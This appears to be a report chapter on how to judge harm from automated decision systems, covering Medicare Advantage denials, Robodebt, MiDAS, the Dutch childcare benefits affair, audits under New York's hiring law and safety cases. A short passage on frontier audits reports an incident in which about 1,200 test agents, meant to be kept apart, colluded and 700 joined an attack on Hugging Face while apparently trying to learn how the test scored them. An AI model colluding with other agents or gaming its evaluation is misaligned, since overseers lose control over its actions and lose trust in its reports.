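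KFF calculated its 81% and 67% figures for Medicare Advantage differently, so the share of appealed denials that insurers overturned didn't necessarily fall in a year. The newer figure, 67%, covers only the largest insurers and non-urgent requests, and it weights each insurer by its membership rather than its number of appeals. Insurers also only had to publish percentages, not counts, so one that reports overturning 0% of denials may have rejected every appeal or received none.

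### Checking denials that nobody appealed

An investigator can narrow the range by having experts judge a random sample of denials again. The HHS Office of Inspector General, the US health department's watchdog, did this in *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022). It sampled 250 prior authorization denials that 15 large insurers issued in the first week of June 2019, whether or not anyone had appealed. Medical coding specialists checked the eligible cases against Medicare's rules, and physicians read the patient's records when a case depended on medical need.

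A review of coverage requests that insurers had denied found that 13% met Medicare's coverage rules. One insurer had refused a walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years, although Medicare's rules set no such limit.

Only 3% of all denials were for requests that met the rules and that insurers approved within three months. More than three quarters of the mistaken denials still stood after three months. When patients or doctors appealed a mistaken denial in the sample, the insurer always reversed it, but most people with a valid claim did not appeal.

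Insurers overturned about 75% of appealed denials from 2014 to 2016, so applying that rate to all denials would have overestimated the 13% error rate almost sixfold. The 13% has a margin of error of roughly four percentage points because the sample was small. Some of the denials counted as errors may also have been allowed, since official guidance didn't make clear when insurers could add their own criteria.

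A similar check on the 2024 denials would cost little compared with the sums involved. If all 380,000 reversals are counted as errors, the share of denials that were wrong could still be anywhere from 9% to 98% without the check. If physicians reviewed 1,000 randomly chosen denials that nobody had appealed and found 100 of them wrong, the estimated share would be about 18%, with a 95% range from about 16% to 20%.

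### Which denials involved AI

Insurers use AI to review some requests, but the Medicare Advantage data don't identify which ones, so we can't compare the overturn rate for AI-assisted denials with the rate for other denials. The government is testing more detailed reporting by plan and type of service, but this still wouldn't show the effect of AI unless insurers also had to record when they used it.

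The best-known dispute concerns nH Predict, an algorithm used by naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that reviews requests for care after a hospital stay. Testimony to the North Dakota Legislature (2025) cites a US Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for such care rose from 8.7% to 22.7% between 2019 and 2022. The investigators alleged that the rise coincided with the use of nH Predict. A lawsuit filed in November 2023 alleges that UnitedHealth relied on the algorithm improperly.

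HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) gives newer figures on requests for skilled nursing facility admission. In June 2024, naviHealth denied 14% of the requests it handled, compared with 11% for insurers that handled requests themselves. Insurers overturned 97% of the naviHealth denials that were appealed.

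A high overturn rate does little to distinguish naviHealth from the others, because the rate across all 19 insurers in the review was 95%. The higher denial rate could come from the algorithm, from instructions to staff or from a different mix of patients. To separate these causes, investigators would need to know what the algorithm recommended in each case and whether the reviewer followed the recommendation.

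### Robodebt

People could appeal throughout three well-known government schemes, but the schemes still caused mass harm for years. The largest was Australia's Robodebt, which began as a pilot in 2015 and ended in June 2020. It used simple arithmetic rather than machine learning. Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, explains that the government averaged a person's income from tax records over two-week periods and compared the result with what the person had reported while on benefits.

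Suppose a student earned A$13,000 from January to June, then lost the job and claimed benefits from July to December. Spread over the year's 26 fortnights, that income averages A$500 a fortnight. The software would count A$500 as hidden earnings in every fortnight on benefits. Unless the student could prove otherwise, the department demanded repayment and often added a 10% fee.

*Unraveling Robodebt* (2023), a University of Sydney interview with the law professor Terry Carney, reports that the Australian government raised 794,000 false debts against about 526,000 people. Only about 5 in 10,000 of the debts reached the appeals tribunal. When tribunal members considered income averaging, the method used to calculate the debts, they usually rejected it. Kyrou counts 431 decisions between 2016 and 2022 that questioned the method and about 114 that accepted it.

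Carney, a tribunal member, ruled in March 2017 that the averaging method was unlawful. The department didn't challenge the ruling or tell the tribunal about it in later cases. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at this level but usually did at the next. In May 2018, an official recommended against challenging another ruling because a challenge would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". The department accepted the rulings it lost in individual cases but kept using the method on everyone else.

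Two test cases in the Federal Court ended the scheme. The government cancelled the first claimant's debt in 2019, shortly before the hearing, which left the court with nothing to decide. It also cancelled the second claimant's debt but refused to pay interest, so that case went ahead. As a result, the scheme lost its legal basis in November 2019.

In May 2020, the government announced refunds of more than A$720 million (The New Daily, 2020). The Independent puts total redress at about A$2.4 billion, including A$1.76 billion in debts that the government cancelled or refunded. The rest includes A$475 million in compensation that the Federal Court approved on 23 June 2026. According to SBS News, about 125,000 people will share this compensation, an average of about A$3,800 each.

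Under the timetable in Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, people who choose a fixed payment should receive it by March 2027, but payments to those who want an individual assessment won't start until mid-2028. Someone who received a false debt in 2016 could wait 12 years. A public inquiry also linked the scheme to suicides, which no payment can undo.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that Australian agencies tell people when they automate decisions, offer a clear path to review and let independent experts examine the algorithms. It also recommended that the Administrative Appeals Tribunal publish important first-level decisions. The Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced it in 2024, must do so, and its president must tell ministers about faults that recur across cases.

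### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to accuse people of benefit fraud from October 2013 to August 2015. The system relied partly on fixed rules and averages, though some headlines call it AI. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017) reported that 72% of the reversals in one batch of cases involved wages that it had averaged over a quarter, much as Robodebt averaged income over a year.

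Michigan's experience is unusually informative because the state reviewed the cases that nobody had appealed. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) gives the results.

| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

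Appeals had resolved only 4,955 fraud cases from the same period, or about 7% of the total. Treating the lack of appeals as a sign of accuracy would have been a serious mistake. The widely quoted 93% error rate comes from an earlier, partial review, as the Small Business Association of Michigan explains.

The agency says that in most of the reversed cases, the person had been overpaid but hadn't intended fraud. So 85% is the error rate for fraud accusations, and the rate for overpayment findings was lower. The distinction mattered little to people the state had wrongly punished. According to the Wisconsin Law Review, the state's fund for penalties and interest grew from $3 million to more than $69 million in about a year.

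Public criticism, lawsuits and pressure from politicians led Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency to stop the automatic decisions and review the old ones. It said in 2017 that it was refunding $20.8 million. In January 2024, a court approved a further $20 million for about 3,000 people, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024). By then, some of the accused had lost their homes or gone bankrupt, and many had spent their earlier refunds on the legal costs of appealing.

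### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

From about 2005 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority accused tens of thousands of parents of cheating on childcare benefits. It could demand the whole year's benefit back, often tens of thousands of euros, over a missing signature or a small unpaid fee.

From 2013, this scheme used a machine learning model trained on past cases to select which applications officials should check. One of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. But officials made the decisions, and the all-or-nothing repayments came from their reading of the law, so much of the harm would have occurred even with a fairer model.

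Many parents appealed, and they often lost. The country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. A low overturn rate at the time would have been misleading evidence that the decisions were sound, because the judges were applying the same harsh rule as the officials.

A persistent lawyer, the national ombudsman, journalists and a few members of parliament exposed the affair. After a parliamentary inquiry called it an "unprecedented injustice", the government resigned in January 2021. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims and promised each at least €30,000.

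### Interpreting a low appeal rate

A low appeal rate can mean that a system makes few errors or that people can't use the appeal process, and the rate alone doesn't favour either explanation. The original Medicare programme, which the government runs itself, requires prior authorization for only a few services. KFF's figures for 2022 show how limited the appeal rate is as evidence.

| Service | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
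| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-emergency ambulance transport | 19.6% | 26.3% |
| Some hospital outpatient care | 6.6% | 22.2% |
| Some medical equipment | 1.5% | 63.9% |

Patients appealed equipment denials least often, yet those appeals were by far the most successful. Perhaps many equipment denials were wrong and few patients knew how to contest them, or perhaps only patients with very strong cases appealed. Reviewing the unappealed denials, or a random sample of them, would settle the question, as Michigan's full review did.

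Another method is to help a random selection of people appeal. Suppose that 5% of the applicants a benefits office refuses normally appeal, and 60% of those appeals succeed, so the office reverses 3% of its refusals. It then phones a random half of newly refused applicants and offers to help with the form, and 20% of that half appeal. If 60% of those appeals still succeed, the office reverses 12% of that group's refusals, which means that many people with good cases had not been appealing. If only 20% succeed, it reverses 4%, and the low appeal rate mostly reflected sound decisions.

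An office could also gather cheaper clues by counting how many people start an appeal and abandon it, asking a sample of refused applicants whether they knew they could appeal, or checking whether its letters mention the software.

Little is known about who does not appeal, because the large datasets on appeals rarely describe the people involved. In Medicare Advantage, the share of denials appealed ranged from 1.6% at one insurer to 19.9% at another, so the insurer and its procedures probably matter a lot. Doctors can also appeal for their patients, which presumably helps people whose doctors have staff for the paperwork. Robodebt mostly affected people on low incomes, many of them ill or disabled, who had to find old payslips to prove that the government's automated calculation was wrong.

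The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain about AI in welfare decisions. Telling some of the British participants that they could appeal to a human increased their trust only slightly. The researchers measured attitudes, so the result doesn't show whether people would appeal.

### Rights to an explanation in the EU

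EU law gives people some rights that would make appeals easier, though the newest ones have little force yet. The main right to contest an automated decision comes from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which has applied since 2018. It restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. If a company relies on a contract or on consent to make such a decision, the person can give their side, contest the result and demand a human review. If a law authorises the decision, as is common with public benefits, that law must include suitable safeguards.

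Article 22 leaves a large gap because it covers only decisions made by software alone. A person whose benefits are stopped that way is in a stronger position than one whose case an official glanced at first. The MiDAS review found that even when an investigator had been involved, 44% of the fraud findings were wrong.

In 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. In a 2025 case, a phone company had refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court said that people in her position are entitled to an understandable explanation of how the software used their data, and that a formula alone isn't enough.

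The AI Act adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions in which a human takes part. Under Article 86, someone seriously affected by a decision based on most kinds of high-risk AI can ask for the main reasons for the decision and the AI's role in it. The article doesn't give them a right to have the decision changed, so they still need the GDPR or national law for that.

Article 86 was due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus didn't directly postpone it, but, as with the duty to report serious incidents, people probably can't rely on it until the delayed rules for high-risk systems apply in December 2027. The Omnibus also postponed the duty to tell people that an organisation is using high-risk AI to make decisions about them. Without that notice, many won't know that AI was involved, so they won't know to ask about it.

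### What organisations do after a harm

Companies rarely explain themselves in public after their AI harms someone. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 entries in the AI Incident Database, and 48 of them included reports that editors had labelled as responses. Only five of those reports were official statements volunteered by a company. These companies promised to learn from the incidents but didn't say what they had learned.

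Richards and colleagues also found tentative signs that organisations get better treatment than individuals. Microsoft published a blog post after its Tay chatbot abused people on Twitter, but opened a formal investigation within a month when another of its AI products harmed an organisation. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, especially when they come from a database built from news stories.

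The picture is less bleak under a broader definition of a response. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) used AI to classify 6,893 news-based records that mentioned an action anyone took after an incident. Courts, police or regulators acted in 34% to 45% of the records, depending on the database. Financial and market measures, which include compensation and removing a product from sale, appeared in 13% to 16%. Denial or avoidance appeared in only 3% to 4%, but companies that stay silent seldom make the news. The researchers didn't check whether anyone carried out the promised actions, so these figures can't show how many people got their money back.

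### Lawsuits as evidence

A lawsuit can reveal things an appeal process doesn't, because courts can order an organisation to hand over its records and one case can cover thousands of people. In the MiDAS case, the claimants' lawyers found that the state had no evidence to support the system's accusations. The State of Michigan (2022) says that the mediator used detailed records to work out how many people the system had affected, how much money the state had taken and how much it had already returned. Outsiders need these figures to judge a claim of limited harm, but the figures only became available about seven years after the automatic decisions stopped.

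An accusation in a lawsuit is weak evidence until someone tests it, and most cases settle before that happens. The size of a settlement isn't a reliable measure of harm either, since it depends on what the claimants know at the time. The first Robodebt settlement, in 2021, paid about A$112 million. A royal commission then uncovered evidence that the claimants' lawyers hadn't had, and a second settlement added more than four times as much.

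Organisations can also avoid rulings by settling or dropping the cases they are most likely to lose. The Australian government avoided a ruling on Robodebt for months by cancelling a single debt. If an operator says that no court has found against its system, we should ask how many claims it settled or dropped before a judge could decide them.

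## Independent audits

An independent audit is an examination against stated criteria by someone the audited body does not control. An operator who settles a lawsuit can keep much of the evidence private, but an audit can bring such evidence out before anyone sues. Companies also use the word "audit" for weaker checks, such as a consultant reading a few documents the company selected.

### What makes an audit evidence

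Suppose a benefits agency announces that an independent auditor found its software "fair and accurate". "Fair" could mean that the software wrongly refuses disabled claimants no more often than other claimants, or only that the agency has a fairness policy. The auditor needs specific criteria, fixed before the audit begins, so that readers know what would have counted as a failure. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) shows how to derive such criteria from a law that requires a "bias audit".

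The auditor also needs to be independent. If the agency picks the auditor, pays it and can replace it next year, the auditor has a reason to be lenient.

The value of an audit can depend on who chooses the sample. Suppose an agency has refused 100,000 claims. If the auditor draws 500 of them at random and finds no wrongful refusals, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.6% on the share of refusals that were wrong. If the agency picks the 500 files, the same result gives no bound, because staff could have left out the files of every claimant who complained.

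Without a duty to publish every audit, an agency could commission three and publish only the most favorable. Someone should also check later that the agency fixed the faults the audits found, because an audit prevents harm only if people act on it.

The US health department's inspector general met most of these conditions when it examined Medicare Advantage denials, because the insurers neither hired it nor chose its sample. Canada's peer reviewers are less independent because the department under review chooses them.

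### What each kind of access reveals

What an auditor can find depends on what the operator lets them examine.

| Subject of the audit | Access needed | What the auditor can find | What the auditor can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paperwork | Internal records, such as test results and minutes | Skipped tests, ignored warnings | Faults that nobody wrote down |
| Outputs | Permission to send the system queries | Wrong or unequal answers to test cases | How often such cases arise in real use |
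| The model itself | Its weights, the numbers it learned in training | Weaknesses that ordinary queries don't bring out | What people do with the output |
| Outcomes for people | Data on real decisions and what happened next | Who came to harm, and how often | Why the system made the mistake |

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) observed in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that recent audits of leading AI systems had relied mainly on queries. If a chatbot refuses a thousand differently worded requests for help with a cyberattack, an auditor who can only send queries still doesn't know whether another wording would work. An auditor with access to the model's weights can search for a successful attack much more efficiently, or retrain the model slightly to see whether it still has the ability. The developer's internal records also help, because they show where its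 staff found problems. Casper and colleagues conclude that auditors should disclose what access they had, since readers need this information to interpret the findings.

The deepest technical access is not always the most useful to an auditor. For example, the full weights of an insurer's claims model wouldn't show which patients went without care.

### A harm that the operator's metric hid

A 2019 study of American healthcare software shows the value of data on real patients. Hospitals and insurers used the software to choose patients with complex needs for extra help, such as more attention from nurses. Its predictions of each patient's care costs were about equally accurate for Black and white patients, so it was fair by that measure.

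*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) used records from a large hospital that ran the software to compare the scores of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients with how ill they were. Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same help. At the score that automatically put a patient forward for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

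This happened because less was spent on Black patients' care, about $1,800 a year less when comparing patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The software correctly predicted lower spending, and hospitals treated this as a sign of lower need. Removing the disparity would have raised the proportion of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Querying the software would probably not have revealed this, because race wasn't an input. An auditor who submitted identical records for a Black patient and a white patient would have received identical scores. The researchers needed a hospital willing to share its records, but they didn't need the model's weights.

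The software's maker repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost. With this version, Black patients were still sicker than white patients with the same score, but the difference was 84% smaller. That figure comes from a test on existing data, so it doesn't show that anyone's health improved. New York regulators told UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary sold the software, to either show that the software didn't discriminate or stop using it.

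### Auditing data that cannot leave the building

Operators often can't share records of real decisions because the records contain private information. Reporters investigating Smart Check, Amsterdam's cancelled model for screening welfare applications, found a way around this. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the city gave them its models and documents, but EU privacy law barred it from sharing how it had scored real applicants.

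The reporters wrote code for the tests they wanted and sent it to the city. Officials ran the code on the real data and sent back only aggregate results, such as group totals, so the reporters never saw an individual's record. The reporters later published their methods and code so that others could check the analysis. As far as they knew, nobody had done this before.

This was better than relying on the city's own bias tests because the reporters chose the questions, which is how they found the bias against applicants with children.

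The reporters still had to trust officials to run the code on complete, unaltered data. As a simple safeguard, the city could give an outsider a digital fingerprint of the data before seeing the tests, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. The fingerprint wouldn't show that the file was accurate to begin with, so the outsider would also need to compare some random entries with the original case files. Another difficulty is that even a total can identify someone when it covers only two or three people.

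The method also depended on the city's goodwill. Lighthouse Reports believes the city was so open because it was confident its system was fair. In earlier investigations, other agencies had taken months or years to release similar information. An auditor examining a less confident operator would probably need a legal right to have the tests run.

### New York City's hiring law

In 2023, New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. *Local Law 144 of 2021* (City of New York, 2021) covers tools that help employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer must have an independent auditor check the tool every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since July 2023.

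The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) gives the definition:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most-selected group

Suppose a tool screens 4,000 applicants and decides who gets an interview.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
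| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White men | 1,000 | 400 | 40% | 1.00 |
| White women | 1,000 | 400 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 1,000 | 400 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 1,000 | 280 | 28% | 0.70 |

Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio of selection rates below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination and calls for investigation. The tool selects 34% of women and 40% of men, so the ratio for women is 0.85. The ratio for Black applicants is also 0.85. An auditor who checked sex and race only separately would find no ratio below 0.8 and would miss the problem for Black women.

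Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.70 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination would still apply.

The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool selected the right people, because it only compares how often groups are selected. A tool that chose applicants by lottery would have ratios close to 1 while rejecting many of the best candidates.

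Many tools give each applicant a score instead of selecting people. For these tools, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. *Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023) argues that this comparison can't reliably detect bias because it ignores differences elsewhere in the range of scores. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, but men get all of the top 20 scores. The ratio of the two shares is 1.00, but an employer who interviews the top 20 applicants will interview only men.

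### Why few employers published an audit

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched employers' websites in late 2023 as job seekers would, for up to half an hour each. The researchers then checked the results and contacted the employers. They found audit reports from 18 of 391 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%). The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so the results may differ in other parts of the job market.

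The low numbers don't show that the other employers broke the law, because the law applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human's conclusion. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet this test, so two companies could use the same tool and only one would need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

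An employer that hasn't published an audit might not use such software, might have decided that the law doesn't cover its software, or might be hiding a bad result. Outsiders can't tell which, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". Nobody knows how many employers the law covers, so nobody can calculate the share that obey it.

The results that employers published looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below that level. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have a financial reason not to post, since the researchers put the maximum fine for not posting at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit based on a published audit could cost far more.

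Selective publication can make a bad market look fair. Suppose 200 employers commission audits and half of them get an impact ratio below 0.8. If 40 of the 100 employers with good results publish them, and only two of the 100 with bad results do, about 95% of the published audits will look good.

Published audits can also leave out the people most at risk. The city lets auditors exclude groups that make up less than 2% of the data, because small numbers give unreliable ratios. Employers omitted a fifth of all impact ratios for this reason, mostly those for Indigenous groups.

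In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that city officials found one problem when they checked the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

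Enforcement depended on complaints, but 75% of test calls by the Comptroller's staff to the city's helpline never reached the right department. A lack of complaints about hiring tools was therefore very weak evidence that the tools were fair. The department agreed to most of the recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools.

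The law has had some effect. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city. *Null Compliance* recommends that the law cover every tool that ranks or scores applicants, regardless of how employers say they use the results, and that it require employers to post their audits in one public place. It also recommends that employers report how their human recruiters treat different groups, because otherwise an applicant who avoids a biased tool may end up with a more biased recruiter.

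### Frontier models

Audits are less developed for frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose AI systems. In January 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit founded by a former OpenAI policy chief, proposed four levels of assurance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines them by how much an auditor must take on trust.

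| Level | Typical length | Access | What the auditor takes on trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1: limited | A few weeks | Queries to several versions of one system, and a few internal documents | Most of what the company says |
| 2: moderate | Months | Also partial access to the model's workings, records of decisions and staff across the company | That nobody is deliberately deceiving the auditor |
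| 3: high | Several years | Full access to every model, and authority to examine anything | That there is no sophisticated deception |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Also surprise inspections, tamper-evident records and several separate audit teams | Very little |

Brundage and colleagues thought that only level 1 was achievable at the time and that the top two levels would arrive in 2027 at the earliest. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) describes level 1 as similar to the outside testing that AI companies already allow. At that level, an auditor could report that three weeks of tests gave no sign that a system can help with new kinds of cyberattack, but couldn't rule out that the company was running a more dangerous system it hadn't disclosed.

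Under the proposal, auditors would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally. The models behind the attack on Hugging Face were in an internal test, so even a thorough audit of the public version of ChatGPT could have missed the danger.

Some outside reviews have already taken place. METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its AI would carry out sabotage, and Brundage and colleagues count this among the first level 1 audits. Outside experts also reviewed OpenAI's safety work on its gpt-oss models. OpenAI and Anthropic have also tested each other's systems, though companies that assess each other have a reason to soften their criticism.

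METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows what outsiders can add, even within OpenAI's limits. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) notes that the first public account described a single system straying from its task. OpenAI's technical report and the outside investigation replaced this with a more alarming account. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test scored them.

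Audits are starting to become a legal duty. Illinois passed the first state law to require them for frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), developers with frontier models and annual revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. They must publish a summary and a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, and give the report to the state.

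The Illinois auditor mainly checks whether the developer complies with the act, which concerns catastrophic risks. A company whose chatbot often gave harmful medical advice could therefore receive a clean report. A customer who reads that the company "passed its annual safety audit" might easily assume that the audit covered such advice.

California has chosen a voluntary approach. One new law sets up a system of independent organisations to assess AI, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. A companion law creates a register of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from offering AI audits, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

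Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have promised the White House that they will each hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI has also backed a federal proposal to make independent audits compulsory.

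### Objections to relying on audits

Audits can be expensive. An expert who spends half an hour on each case would need 500 hours to review 1,000 decisions. A large insurer could afford this, but it might cost a small employer more than the hiring tool. Brundage and colleagues suggest saving the most demanding audits for the most serious risks. Employers can also share the cost. New York lets employers that use the same tool pool their data, and the 18 employers with published audits had only 13 different reports. But pooling can hide a problem at one employer, since the ratio could be 0.9 across 20 companies and still be 0.6 at one of them.

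Companies also worry that auditors will leak trade secrets or reveal weaknesses to attackers. These companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors and to security experts hired to break into their systems. An auditor of AI systems could likewise work on the company's premises under a confidentiality agreement, or send code for staff to run, as the reporters did in Amsterdam.

Redactions in the published report are a harder problem, because they could hide a trade secret or an embarrassing finding. An earlier text of the Illinois General Assembly's bill, *SB0315*, requires developers to describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can. It also exempts the full report from public records requests, so the public would have to rely on state officials to notice an unjustified redaction.

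The most serious objection is that auditors depend on the companies they audit. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron before its collapse in 2001, and auditors approved those of the German payments company Wirecard for years before it failed in 2020. Brundage and colleagues blame such failures on auditors who get most of their income from a few large clients. This dependence could be worse in AI, because there are only a handful of frontier developers to audit.

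Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI audits, replies that an auditor's reputation is at stake, since the Enron scandal destroyed Arthur Andersen. But Andersen collapsed after investors had lost their money, so the threat of ruin hadn't been enough to make the firm careful.

An experiment in India suggests a better way to arrange audits. In Gujarat, factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by third-party auditors and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different arrangement on a random selection of factories. The researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had someone else repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories also reduced their pollution.

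AI regulators could copy most of this by charging developers a fee and assigning the auditors themselves. Repeating the measurements would be harder for AI than for a chimney, because two auditors may disagree about what counts as a dangerous answer unless they have agreed on criteria.

Even an honest audit can falsely reassure people. Many people think that a financial audit guarantees there was no fraud, although auditors promise much less. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed AI assessment system could protect companies more than people. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says that outside assessments don't replace a company's internal safety work. A clear statement of what the auditor could and couldn't examine would help, but only if the company repeats it when advertising the result.

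Audits also go out of date. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit's conclusions lapse automatically when the system changes in ways that matter. Local Law 144 has no such rule and accepts an audit up to a year old, although a vendor could replace the model several times in that time.

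## Combining the evidence, and who has to prove what

A trial, an audit and a count of harms each help answer only one question about a system. To show that a system does little harm, an operator has to connect several kinds of evidence in one argument. Engineers in dangerous industries present this kind of argument in a safety case.

### What a safety case contains

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as an organised argument that uses evidence to show why a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with a top claim about an outcome, such as how many people the system will hurt. "We followed the industry standard" wouldn't qualify, because it describes only what the developer did. Whoever writes the safety case states the claim's scope (the conditions under which it holds) and breaks the claim into sub-claims that evidence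 can support.

The argument is the explanation of why the evidence is good enough. A test score of 97% is evidence, but someone still has to explain why the test cases resemble real ones. A finding that would invalidate a step in the argument is called a defeater. Readers should assume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

According to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Offshore oil followed after the Piper Alpha explosion in 1988, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. With safety cases, a regulator sets the goal and the company explains how it has met it. This suits industries where detailed rules would soon be out of date.

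### A safety case for benefits screening

Take an invented city that receives 50,000 applications for housing benefit a year. Software flags the applications that look ineligible, a caseworker decides whether to refuse each flagged one, and the city pays the rest. In a pilot, the city sent a random half of applications through the software while caseworkers handled the other half alone. Its top claim is:

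> In 2027, caseworkers using version 3 of the software will wrongly refuse no more than 1 in 200 applicants for longer than 30 days. Caseworkers without the software would wrongly refuse at least as many.

One in 200 would be 250 people a year. The city divides the claim into six sub-claims.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Finding that would defeat it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The city has identified the serious harms | Impact assessment, made with claimants and housing advisers | A serious harm that isn't on the list, such as revealing an abuse victim's new address |
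| In the pilot, the software's half met the 1 in 200 limit | Count of errors in 2,000 random applications that outside lawyers decided again after 30 days | Five or more wrongful refusals that the city still hadn't corrected |
| The software didn't add wrongful refusals | Randomised comparison with caseworkers alone | A confidence interval that extends past the margin the city set in advance |
| No group fares much worse | Independent audit of outcomes by disability, nationality and family type | A much higher error rate for one group |
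| People can get a wrong refusal reversed | Appeals, and calls to a random sample of refused applicants | Many refused applicants who didn't know they could appeal |
| The software will work in 2027 as it did in the pilot | Test scores for each update; incident and near-miss records | An unannounced change of model, or caseworkers who approve nearly every flag |

The limit of five comes from a calculation like the rule of three. Four uncorrected refusals in 2,000 applications give a 95% upper bound of about 0.46%, just under the 0.5% limit, while five give a bound of about 0.53%.

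Appeals and incident records both depend on applicants realising that a refusal was wrong, so a badly written refusal letter could keep both counts low. Suppose each source has a 1 in 10 chance of missing a serious fault. If they miss faults for unrelated reasons, the chance that both miss the same one is 1 in 100, but if they always miss the same faults, it is still 1 in 10.

The test scores and the appeals also rely on the city's own idea of a correct decision. If the city reads the law too harshly, as Dutch officials did with childcare benefits, the resulting refusals will count as correct in both. Outside lawyers therefore do the recheck, although they can misread the law too.

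The top claim also depends on all six sub-claims being true. If each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 6 × 5%, or 30%.

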